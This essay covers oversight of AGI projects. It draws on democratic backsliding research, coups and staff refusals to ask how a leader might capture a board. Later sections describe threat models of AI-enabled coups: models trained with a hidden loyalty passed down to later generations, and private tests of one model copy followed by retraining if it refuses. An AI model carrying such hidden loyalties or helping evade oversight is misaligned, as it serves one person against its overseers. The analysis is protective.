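Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped design oversight of content moderation at Meta, thinks AI companies have used the word "constitution" too freely. His essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026) is mainly about what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. The document tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it. The company could also retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

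Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, who supported religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound later kings of Prussia. He argues that a real constitution needs an enforcer the company cannot dismiss and an amendment process it does not control. By this standard, OpenAI's agreement with California is closer to a constitution than anything either company has written for its models, because a court can enforce it.

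Hall is right that a company can abandon such a document whenever it likes. But an outside enforcer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to constrain its author. Magna Carta, for example, collapsed when it had an enforcer but lasted without one. A clear text can serve as a focal point because other people can use it to judge when to object. If Anthropic deleted its own name from that instruction, its employees, customers and rivals could all see the change.

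However, the word "illegitimate" is too vague to work well as a focal point. Anthropic could also train a model on different instructions and leave the published document unchanged. An outside auditor with access to the training data could reduce that danger by checking that the model and the text match. Hall asks for auditors with this access.

As a modest first step, he proposes an external board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. If that failed, it could at least warn the public that a dictatorship seemed to be forming.

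Hall thinks a constitution has to be in place before the capability arrives, because it may be too late to impose one afterwards. He is probably right about the deadline, but meeting it would not be enough, since a project with a decisive advantage could ignore the 90-day delay as easily as it could ignore a court. Before the project has that advantage, the delay could be valuable because it would give engineers time to refuse and governments time to intervene. The board could also warn the public without the project's cooperation, as long as it had seen enough to do so and somebody who heard the warning could still act.

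## How checks are removed step by step

The outside board that Hall proposes could easily warn the public if a leader defied a court or dismissed his directors. Warning the public would be much harder if he weakened one check at a time through proper procedure, because the board would have to explain why a series of lawful changes was dangerous.

The political science paper *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines *executive aggrandizement* as a process in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. These executives already hold office, so they do not need to overthrow anyone. They act through votes, referendums or decrees, and can claim a public mandate for each change.

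This method has largely replaced a cruder one, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power at once. Bermeo counts five such *executive coups* in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, Tandja's in Niger. She thinks leaders choose their methods rationally. Foreign governments now punish coups and send observers to polling stations, so an ambitious leader has reason to prefer methods that are harder to condemn. A charter that forbids only open defiance might give the leader of an AGI project the same reason to prefer such methods.

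### Turkey after 2002

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party won Turkey's election in 2002, and parliament passed more than 500 new laws in his first two years in office. In Bermeo's account, the press was an early target. A 2004 revision of the penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing any subject the authorities considered controversial. Later laws made it easier to sue critics for defamation, block websites and ban broadcasters from covering certain issues.

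Much of the pressure on journalists did not involve prosecution. Many newspapers and television stations belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, so a critical journalist could cost the owner money in its other businesses. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013, more than 80 journalists lost their jobs.

The courts came next. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a single referendum. The president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court, and the legislature took over the courts' power to decide which parties were legal. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law let the intelligence agency collect data from any organisation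 without a judge's permission. In 2017, after a failed military coup, voters narrowly approved giving much more power to the presidency, which Erdoğan already held.

Each step plausibly made the next one easier. Fewer people learn what is wrong with a plan to change the courts when journalists fear prosecution, and fewer judges will protect journalists once the government controls judges' careers.

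The order in which checks are removed varies between countries. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa began with the legislature. In 2007, 82% of voters supported his proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that media censorship is the most common tactic, used in 32 of the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic.

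Some of Erdoğan's reforms also had merits. They took power from soldiers and officials who had shown little respect for democracy, and Bermeo notes that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in them. Anyone who defended the old Constitutional Court had to defend a court that had banned several political parties. Defenders of an AGI project's safety committee could be in a similar position if the committee had been slow or had blocked a model that later proved harmless.

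### Why people tolerate it

Bermeo thinks small changes provoke only fragmented resistance. Few people will march about the membership of an electoral commission, and when judges or journalists object to a change that affects them, the government can dismiss them as a special interest. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) similarly argues, from sixteen cases, that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. In Weingast's terms, a leader who proceeds slowly harms only one group at a time and never gives the groups a focal point.

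But people also tolerate changes that they understand. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask how a series of steps can end in catastrophe without the people it harms reacting in time. In their model, citizens see what the leader is doing and may still decide not to stop him, so the steps do not have to be too small to notice.

The citizens in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace bad politicians with better ones. Each time the leader undermines democracy, he becomes more likely to stay in office even if voters reject him. Voters can try to remove him now, but his challenger may be worse.

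*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version in which a politician's policies reduce voters' welfare by the square of the distance between his position and theirs. Voters are at 0, and the leader is somewhere between 0 and 1. The challenger is at 0 if he is good and at −1 if he is an extremist. Suppose voters face an extremist challenger today.

| Leader's position | Voters' loss under the leader | Extra loss this term if the extremist replaces him | Most that voters could gain per term from a better politician later |
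|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (popular) | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 (unpopular) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Voters who like the leader would have to give up 0.96 now to protect a right worth at most 0.04 a term to them. Unless they are extremely patient, they will let him undermine democracy. Luo and Przeworski call this route to backsliding "populism".

Luo and Przeworski call the other route "polarization". If a leader is so unpopular that voters will oppose him whoever the challenger is, he cannot keep his job by behaving well. He undermines democracy because that is his only hope of staying in office, and voters who expect this have even more reason to oppose him. Luo and Przeworski find that democracy is safe from backsliding only when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens.

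Both routes could occur in an AGI project. Staff who think their chief executive is far more responsible than anyone who might replace her may help her weaken the board. A chief executive who expects the board to dismiss her whatever she does has little to lose by attacking it first. Overseers therefore have a reason to reassure a leader that she will keep her job if she obeys the rules.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how much democracy matters to voters when it conflicts with their other aims. In their model, a voter supports the less democratic of two candidates if

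*αD* > *δ*,

where *D* is how much better that candidate's policies suit her, *α* is how much she cares about policy, and *δ* is how much she cares about democracy. A voter may care a great deal about democracy and still accept a violation if she thinks that enough is at stake.

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed at random in characteristics such as age, profession, party and policies. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The opponent's profile instead included a neutral detail, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

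On average, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. This loss of 11.7 points shrank to 3.5 points when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy typical of real American elections. Only 13.1% of respondents who would otherwise have supported their own party's candidate switched to the other party's candidate when their own took an undemocratic position. Executive aggrandizement was among the undemocratic positions that voters punished least, and they punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaid taxes than for violating democratic principles.

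Respondents understood the question. One to three weeks earlier, Graham and Svolik had asked them to rate the same practices, and the vast majority had correctly called them undemocratic.

Choices between imaginary candidates may not predict real votes, so Graham and Svolik also partly tested their findings against a real election. The day before a 2017 special election in Montana, one of the main candidates for Congress assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

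Engineers at an AGI project might be even more willing to make this trade. If an engineer believes that a reckless rival could kill everyone, *αD* is enormous, and she may support a leader who bypasses the safety committee even though she sincerely values it. The leader can do this openly as long as he convinces her that the rival is that dangerous.

### How often countries turn back

Nord and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026*, published by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to measure democracy. It counts a country as *autocratizing*, or becoming more autocratic, if small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18 over the same period. Ten of those 18 were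 U-turns, in which a country reverses a recent decline, as Brazil and Poland have done.

The number of autocratizing countries has fallen slightly from its peak of 50 in 2021, but this is not clearly good news. Nord and colleagues point out that autocratization ended in Russia and Turkey because it had succeeded, and both are now stable autocracies.

The longer record is more encouraging. According to *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), democracies that experienced backsliding between 1920 and 2019 survived more often than they broke down. It argues that wealth sustains democracy and that competition between parties has a momentum that even determined demagogues struggle to stop. *Democracy in Trouble* compares surviving democracies with similar ones that collapsed, and its explanation is less reassuring. In the survivors, leaders who were trying to dismantle democracy lost their positions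 because they made serious mistakes.

An AGI project would have fewer of these protections. It may have no organised opposition with a right to compete for control, and its leader could use AI systems to avoid the kind of blunder that has stopped some leaders from dismantling democracy. Other projects and governments might provide some competition, but only while they remained strong enough to matter.

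### The same steps in an AGI project

Imagine that foreign spies steal files from an AGI project. The leader restricts the most sensitive safety reports to people with a security clearance, and his own office decides who gets one. Two directors wait months for theirs. When one of them resigns in frustration, the leader proposes a replacement who already has a clearance. The safety team gets a smaller share of the computers because the security work is urgent. A few months later a new model exceeds a danger threshold, and the committee accepts the leader's argument that the threshold was meant for models released to the public.

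No step in this story breaks a rule, and a sensible person could defend each one. The theft was real, and the threshold may well have been badly drafted. But by the end, the committee knows only what the leader tells it and cannot run its own tests.

The table compares these steps with Turkey and with what has happened at AI companies so far.

| Step | Closest parallel in Turkey | Record at AI companies |
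|---|---|---|
| Emergency secrecy | The intelligence agency's exemption from judicial review | Conjecture |
| Control of appointments | The president's power to name 14 of 17 judges | Partly observed |
| Narrowing what overseers know | Prosecution of journalists and bans on coverage | Alleged |
| Allocation of computing power | Government contracts that media owners needed | Reported |
| Reinterpreting thresholds | Moving decisions on party bans to the legislature | Observed |

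The evidence on appointments comes mostly from OpenAI. After its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, three of the four directors who had voted against him left. At Anthropic, the founders will probably control the committee that must consent to appointing the seventh director. In both cases the people running the company have had some influence over who supervises them, though neither case shows a leader filling a board with loyalists.

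Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI's board, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. If accurate, it shows that a board can have full power over a company without knowing about its most important product.

A safety team needs computing power to run experiments, and without experiments it cannot find much evidence that a model is unsafe. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team had never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI may have preferred to use scarce computing power for its products, but a deliberate attempt to weaken the team would have had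 a similar effect.

No AI company is publicly known to have used an emergency to cut off its overseers. The idea that anyone would deliberately plan all five steps together is also conjecture, though some of the steps might happen without a plan. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, while the normal checks still formally existed.

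Speed is another difference from Turkey. Nord and colleagues estimate that the United States declined as far in 2025 alone as countries in the current wave typically have in about a decade, so the process can be quick even among humans. Hadshar doubts that checks that evolved over centuries to work at human speeds will keep working at AI speeds. An AGI project might go through all five steps between two quarterly board meetings. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, which would help overseers keep up. A project's directors would need the same access, on systems that the leader could not secretly alter.

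### How the companies revised their safety frameworks

The best-documented step is revising thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if those safeguards were not ready in time.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued. It would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version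 also introduced regular public risk reports, which should give outsiders more information.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that its rules for model behaviour and use could deal with persuasion better.

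The companies published these revisions and gave reasons that may be correct, and no individual clearly gained power from them, so calling them executive aggrandizement would be unfair. A company can also be cautious when no pledge requires it, as OpenAI was when it slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack.

But the revisions resemble the Turkish reforms in two ways. The people whom the rules constrained could change them through a legitimate procedure, and they did so as the rules were becoming burdensome. Critics then had to argue about details that few people outside the field could follow, such as which insiders a security standard should cover, which fits Bermeo's point about arcane changes. Dropping the pledge to pause was much easier to understand and attracted more attention, but nobody outside Anthropic could stop it.

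The companies' main argument is that competition makes a pause unwise, which implies that a company with a large lead should be more willing to pause. Anthropic's revised policy seems to accept this. But as Anthropic's lead grew and the commitment applied more clearly, outsiders would be less able to enforce it if the company changed its mind again.

### When resistance is still worthwhile

Overseers can object too early as well as too late. Grillo and colleagues describe a general model in which a *restrainer*, such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to oppose a leader's attempt to weaken democracy. Opposition has a fixed downside and succeeds only with some probability.

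Their model covers a single attempt but can easily be extended to a series. Suppose each step harms the restrainer by 5, and mounting a challenge harms it by 4. A successful challenge reverses every step so far. The chance of success starts at 60% and falls by 10 percentage points with each further step, because the leader has gained allies or taken over another court.

| Steps taken | Harm so far | Chance that a challenge succeeds | Expected benefit of a challenge | Worth the cost of 4? |
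|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 3 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 40% | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 30% | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 25 | 20% | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 30 | 10% | 3 | No |

The restrainer has no reason to fight at first because the harm is too small, and by the sixth step she is too weak to win. If a challenge set her back 7 instead of 4, it would not be worthwhile at any stage. A restrainer who looked ahead might act at the first step to prevent the later ones, but she would have to be confident that they were coming.

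The directors of an AGI project could make early resistance easier. For instance, they could compare the project's rules with the original charter once a year, so that they judged all the changes together. They could also pay an independent official to object, which would reduce the burden on individual directors. Both measures would have to be in place before the leader controlled appointments. In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, Carolina Plescia makes a similar point about countries, saying that it is very important to act early because the process is much harder to reverse once institutions are damaged.

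At the end of 2015, Bermeo was cautiously hopeful about Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and Ecuador, where Correa had announced that he would not run again. In Ecuador, Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, broke with him, and voters restored limits on re-election in 2018. In Venezuela, the outgoing legislature filled the Supreme Court with new judges just before the opposition took its seats. The court then blocked the new legislature's laws, and in 2017 President Nicolás Maduro created a rival assembly that took over its powers. The opposition had won the election, but the government already controlled the institutions that could stop it from using its majority. Nord and colleagues rank Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world at the end of 2025.

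In an AGI project, the chance of a successful challenge could fall much faster than it does in the table. A court might have a 40% chance of replacing a captured board one month and no chance the next, if a training run gave the project a decisive advantage in between. Before the project has that advantage, outsiders can in principle reverse the capture, because a regulator can sue and foreign governments can withhold chips. Once the project has it, nobody outside can restore the checks that its leader removed while he was still weak.

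Capturing the board first would also make the leader's later position more secure. If he has already chosen the directors and decides what they know, an AI system that obeys the board will in practice obey him. Employees who would refuse an illegal order may have no reason to refuse an order the board has approved.

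## Staff who can refuse to cooperate

A leader who has captured the board still needs people to carry out his orders, and any of them could refuse.

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked how one tyrant could oppress a whole country. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must be lending him theirs. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him. La Boétie thought they kept serving partly out of habit and partly for profit. Five or six people gain from the tyrant's favour, six hundred gain from those six, and six thousand from the six hundred, until a large part of the country would lose something if he fell.

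David Hume wrote in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that "force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have to rely on opinion. But he added that a sultan could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, as long as he persuaded his own guards to follow him.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that the sources of a ruler's power, including authority, labour, skills and money, all depend on people's obedience. So does the ability to punish, which requires police officers and jailers.

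This is hard to dispute as a description, since no ruler has governed entirely alone, but it is less useful for predicting who can bring a ruler down. Settlers who want a people's land but not their labour lose little when those people refuse to work. Similarly, the leader of an AGI project might be able to ignore a general strike while depending completely on a few hundred engineers.

### What soldiers expect of other soldiers

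Sharp's theory also leaves open why people so often obey a ruler they dislike. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this problem in military coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), interviewing participants in Ghana and comparing coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that most soldiers fear a civil war inside the army, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join, whatever his own politics. Coup leaders therefore try to look as if they have already won, which helps explain why they are so keen to seize the radio station.

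As in Weingast's game, engineers who all object to an order might still all carry it out. Each may think refusing is too risky unless enough others join her. If they all doubt that enough others will, nobody refuses, even though they would succeed if they all did.

### Berlin, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and early in 1920 the government ordered the Ehrhardt Brigade, a force of about 5,000 right-wing volunteers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the brigade into Berlin instead. The defence minister asked the army's commanders to defend the city, but nearly all of them refused to let German soldiers fire on each other. The cabinet fled, and on 13 March Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

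Kapp could not govern. As the cabinet left, an appeal for a general strike went out in the name of its Social Democratic ministers, and the trade unions organised one. By the usual estimate, about 12 million people took part. Trains and trams stopped, and much of Berlin lost its electricity, gas and water. Most senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's instructions. The central bank would not give him money to pay his troops because nobody with the authority to sign for it would do it. Kapp reportedly suggested that the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, take the money by force, and Ehrhardt replied that he was not a bank robber. On 17 March, after Berlin's security police had also turned against him, Kapp gave up, and he later fled to Sweden.

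The strikers had some advantages that an AGI project's staff might lack. The lawful government still existed and had told people whom to obey, and the unions already had members, offices and leaders. Kapp also needed the strikers' services within days. If a project's data centres could run for months without much human help, its leader could wait out a strike.

The generals had also refused an order, and their refusal let Kapp take the city. A few weeks later, many of them obeyed when the restored government sent troops against armed workers in the Ruhr.

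### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken power. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and their tanks were driving into Moscow. Singh finds that coups led from the top of the armed forces usually have the best chance, so this one should have succeeded.

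But its leaders did not look likely to win. They had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside his parliament building and denounced them. That evening, the state television news showed him doing so, along with a press conference at which the hands of the acting president, Gennady Yanayev, were visibly shaking. Officers who had expected a routine takeover now had reason to think that others might not go along with it.

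The plotters planned to storm the parliament in the early hours of 21 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, did not want to attack a building surrounded by thousands of civilians, and General Pavel Grachev held back his paratroopers. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault never happened, and the defence minister withdrew the troops that day.

Participants later disagreed about who had refused what. They had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since Yeltsin rewarded the officers who had helped him and made Grachev Russia's defence minister the next year. Some of the refusals may have been delays by men waiting to see who would win. That would fit Singh's account better than the idea that they all acted on conscience.

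### A general who refused alone

In May 1989 China's leaders decided to use the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. They ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, to bring his troops to Beijing. He refused to lead them. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

His army went to Beijing under other officers. When crowds blocked the first columns, the leadership pulled the columns back and gathered troops from several regions. On the night of 3 June soldiers forced their way through the city and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, and men of the 38th were among those who opened fire.

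Xu had refused in private and almost alone, so other commanders had little reason to expect the army to split. The leadership could also replace him within days, and ease of replacement matters as much here as it does in the model where machines replace a ruler's captains. An AGI project's leader may likewise have little to fear from one principled engineer if ten others can do the same job.

### Protests at Google

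In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles for AI, as Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* recounts. The principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons, which Google dropped in 2025.

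A similar dispute went differently in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon turned to Google and OpenAI. Staff at both companies published a letter asking their leaders to refuse as well. They accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," according to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. Singh's argument about soldiers is similar. The letter began with about 225 signatures, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, and Clubic later reported nearly 1,000.

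Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. OpenAI said that its deal kept similar restrictions. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that Google agreed to "any lawful use" of its AI in classified work. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, the first to do so at a leading AI company. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had helped organise the protests there, resigned in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying "We should have gone on strike this year."

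She may be right that petitions were too weak. Maven was also a small part of Google's business, so Google lost little by giving it up in 2018. Neither dispute shows what staff could win by stopping work at a company with a lot to lose.

### The staff who overruled a board

OpenAI's employees came much closer to such a test in November 2023, when they defended their chief executive against the board. On Friday 17 November the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and gave staff little further explanation. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. By Wednesday OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return.

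OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. They could also have let all the staff leave, and Helen Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But without staff, the board would have had little influence over how anyone developed AI.

Refusing was unusually easy for these employees. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would still have had work if the threat had failed. They could also see how many colleagues had already signed. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal endangered that deal. Others were loyal to him or thought the board had acted unfairly. Nobody can tell from the signatures which motive mattered most.

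Employees who refuse to cooperate could stop a leader from defying a board, but they have also stopped a board from dismissing a leader. People drafting a charter that relies on staff to enforce it should therefore ask what the staff would want to defend. They could also better prepare the board for the possibility of dismissing a popular leader. Directors would need evidence they can show employees on the day of the dismissal, and a few employees whom their colleagues trust should have seen it beforehand.

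### Shares, secrets and resignations

Shares can discourage staff from refusing to cooperate, as well as prompt them to refuse. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. A researcher who has already sold $20 million of shares may find it easier to refuse, because she can afford to lose her job, but shares that she cannot yet sell, or that the company can take back, are more likely to keep her quiet.

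Staff also cannot refuse to take part in a plan they do not know about. Most of the workers who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb. An AGI project could divide its work so that one team collected data, another trained a model on it and a third tested the result, without any of them knowing the model was meant to help the leader control the board. Many scientists at Los Alamos did know about the bomb, but Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left for reasons of conscience when it became clear that Germany was not close to having one.

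Staff who resign lose the power to refuse to cooperate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation like this may alert the public, but it also leaves the remaining staff a little more obedient on average.

Suppose an order needs 60 of a project's 100 engineers, and 45 would refuse it. Only 55 would carry it out, so the order fails. If ten of the 45 had resigned in protest a year earlier and the leader had replaced them with loyal people, only 35 would refuse, and the remaining 65 would be enough to carry out the order.

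### The July letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of several AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could control the results, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" such research. The statement had 1,224 signatures by the time of Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

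The statement differed from a strike, and from the OpenAI letter of 2023, because nobody promised to refuse any work. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the statement and that Meta declined to comment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signer from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

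A letter that a chief executive is glad to sign puts little pressure on him. It may still be useful in a later dispute, because employees at rival companies now know that many of them share the same worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes unions that could coordinate across companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will do so if they don't. An organised group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether researchers there would refuse too. Agreements between unions also attract less scrutiny under competition law than agreements between companies.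 American law protects employees who strike over working conditions but not those who strike over safety in general. The essay argues that this lack of protection hardly matters, because good AI researchers are so scarce that no company would dare to dismiss dozens of them.

Having scarce skills protects staff less than it seems to. Air traffic controllers take years to train, but when nearly 13,000 of them went on strike in the United States in 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced schedule running. Few outsiders could replace a leading AI researcher today, so the essay is probably right for now. But Lovely points out that these researchers are trying to automate their own jobs, and if they succeed they will be among the first to lose their leverage.

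### When the workers are AI systems

Hume thought that even a sultan had to persuade his guards. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. A leader could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with systems that obey only him, and could later replace even the people who helped him take power.

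Some institutions wouldn't openly accept AI systems loyal to one person, so the leader of an AI project might give the systems a hidden loyalty. If AI systems had already replaced most of his researchers, he could have those systems build the loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to the one after that. Eventually an army might buy such systems without knowing whom they served.

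Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's remaining concern is exclusive access. A few executives might keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to plan strategy or break into other people's computers. Employees trying to detect and resist such a plan would then have weaker tools than the executives.

With AI workers, a leader could also avoid the uncertainty that ruined the Moscow coup. The plotters could find out whether the army would attack only by ordering it to. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike to the same instruction, so a leader could try an order on a single copy in private and learn roughly what thousands would do. If the copy refused, he could retrain the model before anyone else knew he had asked. The similarity between copies would help the overseers only if the model refused reliably and the leader could not change it.

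Even partial automation can make refusal harder. Suppose each of 100 engineers has a 60% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. The table shows what happens as AI systems reduce the number of people the leader needs.

| Engineers needed to carry out the order | Refusals needed to stop it | Chance of enough refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | more than 99.9% |
| 40 | 61 | 46% |
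| 30 | 71 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 81 | less than 0.001% |

The engineers are equally brave in every row. Real engineers would watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent. This could make matters worse, because an engineer who knows that 81 people have to refuse will be harder to convince that refusing is worth the risk.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time.

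The index is a rough measure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude itself judge how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. More importantly, the figure does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its staff, because a supervisor who refuses to supervise can still stop the task. To judge how much power the staff have left, outsiders would need to know how few people a company needs to keep training models, and no company has published that number.

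METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had much more access to Anthropic's data between August and October. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

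Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR's conclusions are also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals by saying that the details could help others go faster.

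For now, AI seems to be making Anthropic's researchers more productive without making them unnecessary. It may even give some of them more leverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the slowest step in the company's programming, so reviewers could have delayed a great deal of work by stopping.

Staff may be a weaker check on a leader if a company needs far fewer of them. In one scenario Anthropic has described, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Each of the 100 would matter more than an ordinary employee does today, but a leader could much more easily choose 100 people for their loyalty than 10,000, and pay each of them a fortune.

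Some staff are already helping to train their replacements. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records how they use their computers to train AI models. Meta laid off around 10% of its workforce in the month the petition began.

### Keeping people who can say no

Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development even when AI can do all the work, and that employees keep their influence once the company can replace them. An AGI project could require two people from separate teams to approve every large training run.

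Such a rule helps only if the two people understand what they are approving. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week for further automated review but passes only about 50 to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This would be a poor way to discover a leader's plot if the leader could influence which records people saw, though it may be a sensible way to find accidents.

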